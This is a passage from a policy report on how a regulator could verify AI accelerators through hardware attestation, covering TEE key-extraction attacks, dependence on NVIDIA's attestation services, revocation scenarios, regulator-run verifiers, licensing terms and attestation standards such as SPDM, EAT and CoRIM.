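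Each extraction yields the keys of one machine but casts doubt on every processor of the same design. Intel could revoke a key it knew an attacker had, but a successful attacker would not announce the theft. The affected Intel products are the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 line. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. SC Media reported that AMD took the same position and that neither company planned a fix.

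Treating physical attacks as out of scope is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data center's staff. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are meant to protect against. His objection is even stronger for a regulator, which has to treat the server's owner as a possible attacker.

The researchers also showed that the attack breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs in confidential-computing mode, even though the keys came from the server processor. In that mode the GPU works with a protected virtual machine on the processor, and a remote party trusts the GPU partly because it trusts that virtual machine. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as calling these virtual machines the "trust anchor".

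The consequences for a regulator depend on what it is trying to verify. An operator with an extracted processor key could misrepresent what software was running around a GPU, which undermines certificates for training runs. But the processor key would not give the operator the GPU's own device key. Fleet Intelligence attests only GPUs outside confidential-computing mode, so its identity and firmware checks don't depend on the processor's keys in this way.

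### Outages and retirement

A check through NRAS also needs NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services. NVIDIA's status page lists all three separately, so one can fail while the others work. NRAS may also depend on Amazon. One of its error codes refers to a "Nitro Attestation Document", and Nitro is Amazon's enclave technology.

Using another company's verifier removes only part of the dependence on the chip manufacturer. Intel's Trust Authority can now appraise GPU evidence with a local verifier instead of calling NVIDIA's attestation service (NRAS) for each check, but that verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, according to Intel's documentation. Stored copies of this data can keep checks running through a short outage, though they may not include a recent revocation.

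Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History*, a third-party log of the status page, records 14 outages between July 2025 and April 2026, totaling almost 71 hours. No entry mentions the three attestation services, which suggests they have been fairly reliable, though a status page may omit short failures.

Attestation can also fail on the operator's side. On August 29, 2025, an Intel program that signs evidence stopped working on one server at Phala, a company that rents out protected virtual machines. Every protected machine on that server lost attestation for 201 minutes, and no new ones could start. According to Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025), the company had no monitoring for that program and learned of the problem from a customer about 70 minutes after it began. Restarting the program solved the problem. The hardware and certificates were sound throughout, but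 a regulator would have seen a server that had stopped attesting.

Planned changes can have the same effect on an operator who misses the notice. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services, previously open to anyone, would require a key from each user starting August 15, 2025. On August 5, it released a version of the OCSP service that was incompatible with older software.

On April 2, 2025, Intel permanently shut down its older attestation service for SGX, the enclave technology in its processors. It had given notice, restricted access to the test version in September 2024, and offered two alternatives. According to Intel, many products that used the service were no longer supported, and newer products worked only with its replacement.

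Most data-center customers had already moved to the newer scheme because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. But a processor that supported only the older scheme lost remote attestation even if it still worked. AI accelerators can stay useful for years after the manufacturer stops supporting them, so a law that relies on the manufacturer's service needs to specify how long the service must run, or who takes over its data.

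### 40,000 GPUs without a valid identity

Suppose 100,000 Calder GPUs attest every day, and Calder certified 40% of them under one intermediate certificate. Calder discovers that someone has copied the certificate's private key and revokes the certificate. At the next daily check, 40,000 GPUs fail, although nothing about them has changed.

Calder can issue new certificates for 2,000 GPUs a day, so the last owners of the 40,000 GPUs wait 20 days. If the regulator allows only GPUs with a current pass to run, operators lose 420,000 GPU-days, worth about $20 million at a rent of $2 per GPU-hour. If Calder replaced all the GPUs instead, at $30,000 each, it would cost $1.2 billion.

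The regulator could spare thousands of honest operators these losses from Calder's mistake by accepting the revoked certificate for 20 days. But that would also help the few operators the checks are meant to catch. One who had bought the stolen key could move 300 GPUs abroad and use the key to fake attestations from 300 nonexistent GPUs in their place.

The regulator has a middle option because the thief has the intermediate key but not the keys inside the chips. It could keep accepting device keys it registered before the theft and refuse any new ones under that intermediate. It could also keep collecting signed reports from all 40,000 GPUs, then appraise them again once Calder issued the new certificates.

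This works only if Calder knows when the theft happened. If the thief had the key for six months before anyone noticed, the register may already list GPUs that don't exist. Suppose 500 of the 40,000 listed are fake. Inspectors who asked to see 200 GPUs chosen at random from the register would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.9875²⁰⁰) of picking at least one that the operator couldn't produce.

After a failure like Infineon's, the compromise would not work, because an attacker could hold the real key of a registered chip. The regulator would have to accept doubtful evidence for a while or rely on something other than signatures, such as visits.

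False alarms also give cheating operators an excuse. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. Several older drivers did not recognize the change, so sound GPUs failed attestation until their owners upgraded. NVIDIA advised customers to cite its notice when explaining to their security teams that such failures were not breaches. An operator who had tampered with a GPU could have cited the same notice to a regulator. The regulator could have told the cases apart by requiring the upgrade and a new check within a few days.

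A regulator therefore needs a third category, "unverified", with a deadline and no immediate penalty. NRAS's error codes would help, since they distinguish a revoked certificate from a status service that NRAS can't reach. Software that recorded only whether a chip passed would lose that distinction. The deadline could be longer for a mass revocation than for an outage, much as browser makers sometimes phase out a certificate authority to avoid breaking every site that uses it.

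The regulator should set that deadline itself, because a manufacturer may extend its own. Intel once planned to let relying parties use attestation to enforce a set of security updates, then moved the target date to April 18, 2023, at the latest. In *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates*, Intel forum moderator Sahira_Intel attributed the delay to feedback from partners and functional problems with some of the affected products. The delay may have spared honest customers a broken update, but it also gave anyone exploiting the old flaws more time.

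## Verifiers run by the regulator

A regulator that runs its own verifier can set such deadlines itself and doesn't need the manufacturer's help with each check. Verifying a signature takes only a public key. The other inputs are certificates, revocation data and reference values, which the manufacturer signs once and anyone can then copy. According to an informal IETF wiki page, chipmakers' existing services distribute this data openly because verifiers need it to be authentic and available but not secret.

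### The appraisal, step by step

Suppose Calder's regulator stops using Calder's service and installs a verifier in its own offices. It first pins Calder's root certificate, meaning it stores that certificate and accepts no other root. If the regulator pinned a false root, whoever made that root could certify GPUs that don't exist, so the regulator should get the certificate by more than one route and check that the copies match. NVIDIA ships the root for its GPUs as a file in the Attestation SDK. A regulator could compare that file with copies from several customers and with one that NVIDIA delivered in person.

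The regulator also archives everything Calder publishes for verifiers, with the date on which each item arrived. It then handles each check as follows:

1. **Challenge.** The regulator generates a random nonce, notes the time and sends the nonce to the operator.
2. **Evidence.** The operator returns the GPU's signed report and certificates. The regulator saves both unchanged before judging them.
3. **Signature.** The verifier confirms that the report contains the nonce and that the key in the GPU's last certificate matches the signature.
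4. **Chain.** The verifier checks each certificate against the one above it until it reaches the pinned root. It ignores any root that the operator supplied.
5. **Revocation.** The verifier looks up each certificate in the newest signed revocation list in the archive and records that list's date.
6. **Measurements.** The verifier finds the archived reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver versions, checks Calder's signature on them and compares them with the report.
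7. **Policy.** The verifier applies the regulator's own rules, such as how old a firmware release or a revocation list may be.
8. **Result.** The verifier signs "pass", "fail" or "unverified" and logs the result with a digest of every input.

The regulator contacts the operator in the first two steps and contacts nobody after that. Because the log identifies every input, an auditor can repeat the appraisal a year later and should get the same result.

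Each entry in NVIDIA's manifests has a number, a flag that marks it as active or inactive, and one or more acceptable digests. Let *mᵢ* be the GPU's measurement number *i*, and *Rᵢ* the set of acceptable digests for it. The firmware check in step 6 passes if *mᵢ* is in *Rᵢ* for every active *i*.

This rule skips any measurement that has no active reference value. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore such measurements for its external roots of trust. A regulator could leave these measurements out of the verification result but still save them. If one of them later changed on 300 machines belonging to a single operator, the regulator would have grounds to ask why.

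### What the chipmakers publish

NVIDIA, AMD and Intel publish most of what these steps require, although AMD and Intel do so for server processors rather than AI accelerators.

| Input | NVIDIA GPUs | AMD server processors | Intel server processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certificates for one chip | The GPU and its driver supply them | AMD's download service | Usually in the evidence |
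| Revocation data | Signed answers to online queries | Signed list | Signed lists |
| Firmware reference values | Signed manifests | Version numbers in the chip's certificate | Signed list of security versions |

NVIDIA's reference values are easy to archive. Anyone can get the list of manifests without an account, according to NVIDIA's *Get RIM IDs*, though the download commands in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* include a developer's access key. A small program could fetch the list every night and download any new manifests. The sample reply in the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* includes a digest of the manifest and the date of its last update, so the program could also detect if NVIDIA replaced a manifest without changing its name.

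Revocation is harder to check offline. NVIDIA documents an online query service for its GPUs rather than a downloadable list. The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is dated September 11, 2024, with the next update due the following day. A regulator could collect signed responses every night and work from those, but after a day without contact its revocation data would be out of date.

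NVIDIA already includes an address for downloading a revocation list in the certificate for the reference values of its ConnectX-7 network adapters. A regulator could reasonably ask for the same for GPUs.

AMD's processors fit the algorithm better. The IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes a public service, run by AMD, that provides the root certificate, the intermediate certificates and a certificate specific to each physical processor and its firmware versions. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS* (2025) also covers downloading the revocation list and fetching certificates for new firmware versions in advance. A regulator could therefore have the new certificate before an operator installs an update.

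Intel designed its current scheme for processors, which covers SGX and TDX (its technology for protected virtual machines), to work with verifiers that other parties run. Besides the evidence, a verifier needs signed data that Intel calls "collateral". This includes revocation lists, the identity of the Intel program that signs evidence, and a file for each processor model that sorts security versions into categories such as "up to date" and "out of date". Each file gives its issue date and the date by which Intel will replace it, typically about a month later. A data center can keep copies of the collateral on its own caching server, and the verifier never has to send Intel any evidence.

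A category such as "out of date" partly reflects Intel's opinion about which fixes matter, and the regulator doesn't have to follow it. For example, the regulator could accept an out-of-date processor for 60 days after a new release and then reject it, even if Intel preferred a different grace period.

### Software a regulator could run

NVIDIA's Attestation SDK can appraise evidence locally instead of sending it to NRAS. NVIDIA publishes its code under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and change it. The SDK also works on GPUs in confidential-computing mode, which Fleet Intelligence does not cover.

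By default, the local verifier still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. But the regulator can change how it gets both. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* describes how to read reference-value manifests from a local folder, which could be the regulator's archive, and *OCSP Client* describes a cache that keeps certificate status responses for a chosen time. For sites with no internet connection, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, a program that stores reference values and status data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

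NVIDIA's local verifier also collects the evidence, so it normally runs on the machine it is checking. This works for a customer checking its own GPUs, but a regulator couldn't rely on the result, because the operator controls the machine and could alter the verifier to report a pass. The regulator should let the operator's copy of the SDK collect the evidence, then appraise it on a separate machine.

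Veraison is one of two open-source projects that offer verifiers for chips from several companies. It is run by the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium and lets suppliers submit endorsements and reference values, which it stores and uses to appraise evidence. This would suit a regulator, which could decide whose submissions to accept. However, the attestation schemes it listed in 2024 were mostly for Arm processors and general-purpose security chips, and none were for NVIDIA's GPUs. Outsiders can extend the software, as Oracle (2025) did by writing an extension for AMD's server processors and a tool to build reference values. A regulator would probably have to pay someone to do the same for GPUs.

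According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee (the verifier that by default passes GPU evidence to NRAS) has three parts. One appraises evidence, another stores reference values, and the third releases secrets, such as decryption keys, to machines that pass. A regulator could use only the first two, since it wants a record of the result rather than a way to unlock data.

Both projects handle each type of chip with a plugin, a separate piece of code that interprets that chip's evidence. *TrustMee* (2026) points out that whoever runs the verifier must keep every plugin current, and that a compromised plugin could impersonate other types of chip. It proposes instead that the evidence arrive with its own checking program, which the verifier would authenticate and run in an isolated environment. This would save a regulator work, but if the chipmaker wrote and signed the program, the chipmaker's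 code would again determine what passes.

### When another brand still uses NRAS

Buying a verifier from another company may not provide an independent check. Intel Trust Authority, for example, checks the signature on NRAS's result for a GPU and copies that result into its own token. Intel (2026) warns that if NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error and issues no token. If NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes.

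Red Hat, a software company that sells a version of Trustee, describes its product as a proxy for NRAS. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* describes two modes. In remote mode, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS and applies its own policy to the response. In local mode, Trustee compares the measurements itself without connecting to NVIDIA, but the customer must enter the expected digests by hand. Red Hat doesn't support local mode in version 1.12 of the product that uses it, and it offers GPU attestation only as a preview, which it advises customers not to use in production.

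Smaller tools have the same dependence. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* introduces code from outside NVIDIA that collects evidence independently but verifies it through NVIDIA's NRAS.

A regulator can detect this in two ways. Reading the full token may be enough, because the GPU section of Intel's sample token lists NRAS as the issuer. But a vendor could omit that field, so a better test is to block the verifier's connection to NVIDIA and submit a fresh report. If the verifier still returns a result, it must have done the comparison itself, though perhaps with reference values it downloaded from NVIDIA earlier.

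### License terms

The SDK's code is open source, but NVIDIA (2026) requires a paid license for commercial use of its attestation software and services, including NRAS, the reference value service and the certificate status service. Use is free only for developing a product. The terms, last changed on September 4, don't mention regulators. A government office enforcing a licensing law isn't developing a product, and its use isn't obviously commercial, so it's unclear whether it would need a paid license.

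If the regulator took the paid license, it would get a service-level agreement but would also have to keep records of its use during the subscription and for three years afterward. NVIDIA or an independent auditor could inspect those records once a year, or more often after a violation. A regulator might object to showing NVIDIA when and how often it had checked NVIDIA's customers.

Earlier terms for the free services were stricter in one respect. NVIDIA (2025) limited the services to internal testing, development and research, and barred customers from using their output to develop competing products without written approval. A verifier that took over work from NRAS might count as a competing product.

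The Apache license lets a regulator run the SDK's code in production, but it doesn't entitle anyone to NVIDIA's services. It is also unclear how the license fits with the 2026 terms, which also cover the SDK. A legislature could avoid the problem by requiring any company that sells accelerators in the country to publish its root certificates, reference values and revocation lists, and to let official verifiers copy and keep them for free.

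### What the regulator gains

The greatest gain for a regulator that runs its own verifier is control over the appraisal policy. Under the IETF draft on endorsements, a manufacturer may suggest how to compare values, but the verifier's owner makes the final decision. This matters when a failure has an innocent explanation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known fault in which a GPU fails attestation because measurement record 9 doesn't match. Stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again clears the fault, but an ordinary reboot doesn't.

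A regulator could mark such a GPU "unverified" and require a restart and a new report within 24 hours. It should keep the first report, because a restart could remove whatever a cheating operator had loaded. If record 9 failed repeatedly at one operator but rarely elsewhere, the regulator could send an inspector.

The regulator also gets better records, because it holds the GPU's signed reports rather than NRAS's conclusions and decides how long to keep them.

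The manufacturer learns less about the operators, though how much less depends on the setup. A local verifier that queries NVIDIA's status service about a GPU's certificate reveals the certificate's serial number, the time of the check and the verifier's internet address. A regulator that checked a suspect's 200 GPUs in one morning could therefore reveal an investigation. Checking every registered GPU each night would hide which ones interested the regulator, but would give NVIDIA a copy of the register. A downloadable revocation list would avoid both problems.

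Finally, the regulator can keep working when the manufacturer's services stop. Suppose Calder's home government orders it on March 1 to cut off the regulator's country. The regulator could still appraise every GPU that runs a firmware release in its archive, but it would get no reference values for later releases and no notice of certificates that Calder revokes after that date. Operators would have to stay on old firmware, whose flaws would become better known over time. The archive might be good enough for some months, but it would work poorly as a replacement for years of support.

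Expiry dates would also cause problems. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's certificates are valid until 9999, but the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027. After that, the regulator's policy would have to accept archived reference values whose certificates were valid when the regulator received the values.

A regulator that runs its own verifier also has to protect its signing key, keep its software current and guard evidence that would interest spies and competitors. Operators that worry about what NVIDIA knows may worry just as much about the regulator's database of their hardware.

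### What it still takes on trust

A regulator that runs its own verifier still has to trust what the manufacturer signs. The verifier would accept a GPU that doesn't exist, or a firmware release with a hidden function, if Calder had signed for it. It would also fail to detect a flaw in the silicon.

Some of the measurements would also mean little to an outsider. According to NVIDIA's *RIM Introduction*, the company's reference values cover hardware settings, startup firmware, the state of the GPU during startup and operation, low-level code that the driver loads, and "signed opaque data", which consists of proprietary structures. A regulator can confirm that the opaque data matches NVIDIA's value without knowing what it represents.

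A pass also doesn't show that the whole driver is unmodified. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum altered the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the host's operating system, and the GPU still passed. According to the reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". An operator could therefore change the software that reads a GPU's activity counters without affecting the attestation result. To detect this, the regulator would also need evidence from the host processor, and so would rely on Intel or AMD as well as NVIDIA.

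Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using protected processor environments for AI governance. A regulator that runs its own verifier still has this problem. Appraising the evidence protects it from a manufacturer that judges its customers leniently, but hardly at all from one that lies about its chips.

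### Testing the manufacturer

A regulator can test some of the claims it can't verify directly. It could start by buying GPUs anonymously through ordinary resellers, in case Calder prepared special samples for official laboratories that behave differently from the chips it sells. The laboratory could compare the purchased chips' measurements with those of Calder's samples under the same firmware, open a few of the purchased chips, and run known workloads to see whether the GPUs report them correctly. To stay anonymous, it would have to avoid connecting the purchased chips to Calder's services, or at least connect from an address that didn't belong to the government.

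Purchases work well for detecting widespread changes. If Calder had altered 1% of the GPUs it sold in the country, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. But if it had altered only 20 out of 60,000, the chance would be about 10%. Calder would probably have sent those 20 to a particular operator, so the regulator would be unlikely to find them on sale. Purchases also wouldn't reveal a false certificate for a nonexistent GPU. To look for targeted changes, the regulator would do better to pick GPUs at random from operators' racks.

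As another test, the regulator can send the same evidence to its own verifier and to NRAS. If only NRAS passes a GPU, NVIDIA may be more lenient about old firmware, or the regulator's archive may lack a recent manifest. If only the regulator's verifier passes it, NVIDIA may have just revoked a certificate. Most disagreements will probably have ordinary causes like these. The regulator should look for patterns, such as NRAS accepting a flawed release for 60 days from large customers but only 10 from small ones.

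The regulator can also test NRAS with reports whose correct result it already knows. It could submit a report from one of its own GPUs running a withdrawn firmware release, or a genuine report with one byte changed, and confirm that NRAS rejects both. It could also request the same manifest from networks in several countries and compare the digests to check whether the manufacturer serves one country a different file. Sending NRAS only a random sample of reports would limit what NVIDIA learns.

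Comparing two verifiers' results can expose an unfair or careless verifier, but not a dishonest endorser, because the endorser's false certificate would mislead both verifiers equally. Having more verifiers vote would not solve this problem either.

A regulator can find out what an approved digest represents only by reviewing the firmware. NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel driver since 2022, but not the source of the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, so a regulator would have to negotiate access to it. The regulator would also have to build the firmware from that source and check that its digest matches the published reference value. Britain's inspectors could not establish this link between source and firmware for Huawei's equipment.

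Such reviews are slow even when the manufacturer helps. Google said in April 2023 that its specialists had spent nine months examining Intel's TDX with Intel's cooperation and had confirmed ten security problems. TDX is only one component of a processor, and NVIDIA releases new drivers several times a year. A regulator could review one release thoroughly, then only the changes in each later one. Its policy could keep operators on a reviewed release until the next had been reviewed. Operators would sometimes have to wait for security fixes, so the regulator would need a faster procedure for urgent ones.

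## Common formats for evidence and endorsements

A regulator's verifier needs code to read each vendor's evidence, certificates and reference values, so a regulator that can appraise NVIDIA's GPUs has to repeat almost all of that work for the next vendor. If five countries each ran a verifier for six vendors' chips, they would need 30 such pieces of code. With common formats, 11 would be enough, one for each vendor to write its data and one for each verifier to read it.

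Industry groups and the IETF have written a format for nearly every step between the chip and the regulator:

| Standard | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | Getting certificates and measurements out of a device | Published, and partly an ISO standard |
| DICE | Identity certificates that change with the firmware | Published industry specifications |
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT) | Signed claims about a device | RFC 9711, published in April 2025 |
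| CoRIM | Endorsements and reference values | IETF draft 12, near the end of working-group review |
| AR4SI | Common meanings for attestation results | IETF draft 10, expired November 19 |
| EAR | A token that carries those results | IETF draft 4, expired November 27 |

### From the device to the result

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines how a computer requests evidence from a device inside it, such as a GPU or network card. The computer requests the device's certificates, then sends a nonce and requests measurements. The device returns the measurements in numbered blocks and signs them together with the nonce. SPDM fixes the layout of the blocks, but the vendor largely decides what each block measures.

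DMTF, an industry association, maintains SPDM. In April, DMTF (2026) reported that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted version 1.3.1 as ISO/IEC 25706:2026. By then, DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) had reached version 1.4.0. NVIDIA uses version 1.1 in its network devices. A rule that required SPDM without specifying a version would cover all three.

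DICE, the scheme under which a chip certifies its own firmware-dependent key, comes from another industry body, the Trusted Computing Group. Each layer of firmware gets a secret that depends on the layer before it:

*sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ, H(cₙ₊₁))*

Here *sₙ* is the secret of layer *n*, *cₙ₊₁* is the code of the next layer, *H* computes a digest and *F* is a one-way function. The device derives a key pair from each secret, and each layer certifies the next layer's key. If an operator alters one layer's code, that layer and every later layer get different keys.

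A device can issue an Entity Attestation Token (EAT) as evidence, and a verifier can issue one as an attestation result. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) has returned EATs since July 2023, almost two years before the format was final. Their `secboot` claim takes its name from an early draft. The RFC calls the corresponding claim `oemboot`, so software written from the RFC alone would miss `secboot`.

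A Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a compact binary file of endorsements and reference values. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records who made each statement about a device. If a digest reported by the device matches the manufacturer's reference value, the verifier adds the manufacturer's name to the entry for that digest. A regulator could use this record to see which conclusions depend on the manufacturer alone. The draft, dated November 1, 2026, is in "last call", the working group's final round of comments.

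Results need a common format too, because a regulator would otherwise have to learn each verifier's vocabulary. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI) (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a format in which a verifier can score up to eight aspects of a device, such as its hardware, configuration and running code, each with a whole number from −128 to 127. For hardware, 2 means genuine, 32 means genuine but with known vulnerabilities, and 97 means the verifier should recognize the hardware but doesn't. A score of 0 or 1 means the evidence was missing or unreadable, and −1 means the verifier malfunctioned. These three scores would suit the "unverified" category that a regulator needs.

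*EAT Attestation Results* (EAR) (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) puts these scores into an EAT. The token identifies the verifier's software and can name the policy it applied. It can also list the attester's claims separately from the verifier's conclusions, and include the original evidence. NRAS's token doesn't include the evidence, so EAR would be an improvement for a regulator, but only if the verifier filled in these optional parts.

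IETF drafts expire after six months unless updated, so the IETF hasn't necessarily abandoned the two result drafts that expired in November. But EAR's section on security considerations was still a placeholder, and it would be premature to write either draft into law.

### One firmware version, four formats

Suppose a regulator wants a column called "firmware version" in its chip register, so that it can find every affected device when someone discovers a flaw. Here is what it would get from four devices, with made-up numbers for AMD:

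| Device | What the vendor's data contains | Entry in the register | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPU | A driver manifest marked 590.16 and a separate VBIOS manifest | 590.16 | The VBIOS version |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-7 network card | 28.39.4082 inside two names, and a measurement that reads 1.0.0 | Either number | What the number refers to |
| AMD server processor (Genoa) | Four security version numbers, such as 4, 0, 22 and 213 | 4.0.22.213 | Which component each number describes |
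| Intel server processor with TDX | Sixteen security version numbers, which Intel's files sort into categories | "Up to date" | The numbers, and the date of the judgment |

The GPU is the easiest case because NVIDIA puts the version in a labeled field, `colloquialVersion`, and the verifier checks that it matches the version the GPU reported. The register still needs a rule for ordering versions, since 590.16 is lower than 590.9 as a decimal but higher as a release number. EAT's version claims can include a code for the numbering scheme, which prevents this mistake.

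The network card's release number is harder to extract. An IETF wiki page decodes a real ConnectX-7 manifest from 2025, in which the number appears only within two text identifiers, joined to a product name in one and a device number in the other. The first measurement is the bytes 00 00 00 01, which NVIDIA had not documented for this card. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* describes the same block on the next model as the firmware configuration, with the major version in the last byte. Read that way, the bytes give 1.0.0, but software that read them in the opposite order would record 0.0.1. A regulator's software could instead extract the release number, 28.39.4082, from one of the identifiers, but it would break if NVIDIA changed how it builds its names.

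AMD and Intel use security version numbers, which rise when the vendor fixes a vulnerability. Two releases with the same numbers look identical in the register, even if one contains new functions. Intel's category can also go out of date when Intel revises its files, even if the machine hasn't changed.

A common result format would hide these differences. All four devices could receive a 2 for hardware, and if someone reported a flaw in firmware 28.39.4082, a regulator that had kept only the scores could not find the ConnectX-7 cards running it. Verifiers might also score different things, because AR4SI puts firmware under "hardware" and code loaded into memory under "executables", and the firmware that a driver loads onto a GPU could fit either. The register should therefore have one row per component, with the version, the numbering scheme, the party that asserted the version, and a link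 to the original evidence.

### NVIDIA's network devices and GPUs

NVIDIA has adopted most of these standards for the network devices that connect GPUs into clusters. In its documentation, NVIDIA uses the IETF's role names, calls itself both endorser and reference value provider, and presents the arrangement as a way to let others build verifiers.

BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, has a chain of six certificates, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. Three come with the card's software image, and NVIDIA adds the fourth during production. The card generates the last two each time it starts. One contains a digest of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable code, and the other contains a digest of the firmware that runs afterward. The last key in the chain signs the SPDM measurements.

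Each digest in these certificates follows an object identifier, a dotted number that tells software how to read the data after it. BlueField-3 uses 2.23.133.5.4.1, which NVIDIA acknowledges is "technically reserved" for a different structure, called TCB Info. That structure has optional fields for the vendor, model, version and security version. BlueField-3 supplies only a firmware digest under that identifier, because NVIDIA followed a draft of the DICE specification. A verifier written from the current registry would try to read the digest as TCB Info, so it might reject a card that has nothing wrong with it. A programmer who knows about the difference can handle it in a few lines of code.

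NVIDIA signs its CoRIM files under a separate three-level certificate hierarchy. NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes a CoRIM root certificate, an intermediate certificate for each product, and a certificate for the key that signs that product's files. The ConnectX-7 signing certificate is valid for 15 years, until the end of 2039.

The ConnectX-7 file gives a web address for the signing certificate and a digest for checking the download, rather than including the certificate itself. The IETF page recommends including the whole certificate chain. A forger could insert the address and digest of a false certificate, so the regulator must still trace the certificate up to a CoRIM root that it has pinned.

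The ConnectX-7 file departs from the standard in other ways:

- It names no profile, the document that would tell a verifier which vendor conventions apply.
- Its reference values name NVIDIA as the vendor but don't identify the product. A verifier that stored them apart from the file could not tell which device they describe.
- It has two outer markers that a later CoRIM draft removed. The IETF page strips them out before opening the file with a standard tool.

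The third problem may recur because NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* still follows draft 6 of the specification and warns that this may change once it is final.

For GPUs, NVIDIA uses an older standard, the software identification (SWID) tag:

| | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Network devices |
|---|---|---|
| Format | SWID, a text file in XML | CoRIM, a binary file |
| Signing certificates | Inside the file | At a web address, for ConnectX-7 |
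| Firmware version | A labeled field | Part of a name, for ConnectX-7 |
| Measurements not used for comparison | Can appear, marked inactive | Left out |

The older format is easier for a regulator to use in several ways. It is also a standard. NSA's *Firmware Validation for a PC Component* says that devices with DICE may use either a Trusted Computing Group manifest, which can be a SWID tag, or CoRIM. A rule that required "a standard format" would therefore let one company keep publishing in two formats.

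### Do standards reduce dependence on the maker?

Standards make it easier to add or replace a verifier. A regulator that disliked its supplier could switch to another without asking every chipmaker to convert its data. Standards save less work than the count of 30 against 11 suggests, because each deviation from a standard needs its own code, and chip designs differ enough to need their own profiles. For example, IETF's draft *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026) covers only the endorsements for Arm's confidential-computing design.

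Vendors can agree on a shared record when a large customer needs one. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that combines results for Intel's protected virtual machines and NVIDIA's GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its authors work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. Fleet Intelligence attests only GPUs outside confidential-computing mode, which the draft does not cover.

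Common formats do not make an endorsement more truthful. A deceptive reference value from Calder could follow the CoRIM draft, and all five countries' verifiers would accept it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that an unexplained digest means nothing if a state has forced a cloud provider to run a compromised build, and argues that a digest is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit.

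CoRIM can record such a tie, although someone still has to do the independent review. The manifest's creator must sign it, but Birkholz and colleagues let other authorities sign the same file. A laboratory that had reviewed Calder's source code could add its signature, and the regulator's policy could require both signatures. One example from Fossati and colleagues includes a device's security certificate number, the testing laboratory's name and the level it certified.

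Vendors also control what their chips report. *Reference Integrity Manifest* explains that NVIDIA's network manifests include only measurements that affect the device's security, and NVIDIA decides which those are. NVIDIA's claims list for GPUs has no location claim, though not for lack of a format, since RFC 9711 defines one with latitude, longitude and accuracy.

A standard format can hide how weak a claim is. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) proposes one format for verified locations, whichever method produced them. This would help a regulator that receives locations from several vendors. But a reported location of "Malaysia" could then be based on servers timing the GPU's responses or on a verifier accepting the operator's word, so the regulator should also require the method and margin of error. The IETF's working group had not adopted Richardson's draft, which was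 due to expire in September 2026.

### What a rule could require

A government could put format requirements into contracts for its own data centers, or make them a condition for selling accelerators to licensed operators. Either rule could require that:

1. the device gives signed SPDM measurements to whoever runs the host, using the requester's nonce, without contacting the vendor;
2. the vendor publishes reference values with the full certificate chain, and names the exact version of the format and its profile;
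3. the vendor documents every measurement block, including those it leaves out of its manifests;
4. each component's firmware version has its own labeled field and numbering scheme;
5. a minimum set of claims covers identity, model, firmware and debugging status, plus any location or usage claims that the license depends on;
6. any result from the vendor's verifier includes the original evidence and identifies the policy applied.

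The regulator should test compliance by trying to use the data. It could give two software firms with no ties to the vendor the vendor's documentation and ten saved reports, two of them altered. Both firms should reject the two altered reports and record the same firmware versions for the other eight. ConnectX-7, as documented in 2025, might well have failed this test, because one firm could have recorded its firmware version as 28.39.4082 and the other as 1.0.0.

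The rule can cite SPDM and RFC 9711 by version now. For CoRIM, it could accept a documented draft today and give vendors 12 months to switch to the RFC once the IETF publishes it. Some devices already in use may be unable to change the certificates they generate at startup. The regulator could accept those certificates if the vendor published a description of how they deviate from the required format and free code to handle the difference.

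A small country may have little power to enforce such a rule, since a vendor could stop selling there. The country would do better to copy requirements that large buyers already impose. NVIDIA says that attestation on its network devices follows guidelines from the Open Compute Project, whose members include some of the biggest data-center operators. Adding to those guidelines may therefore achieve more than creating a separate national format.

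## Several verifiers and threshold rules across states

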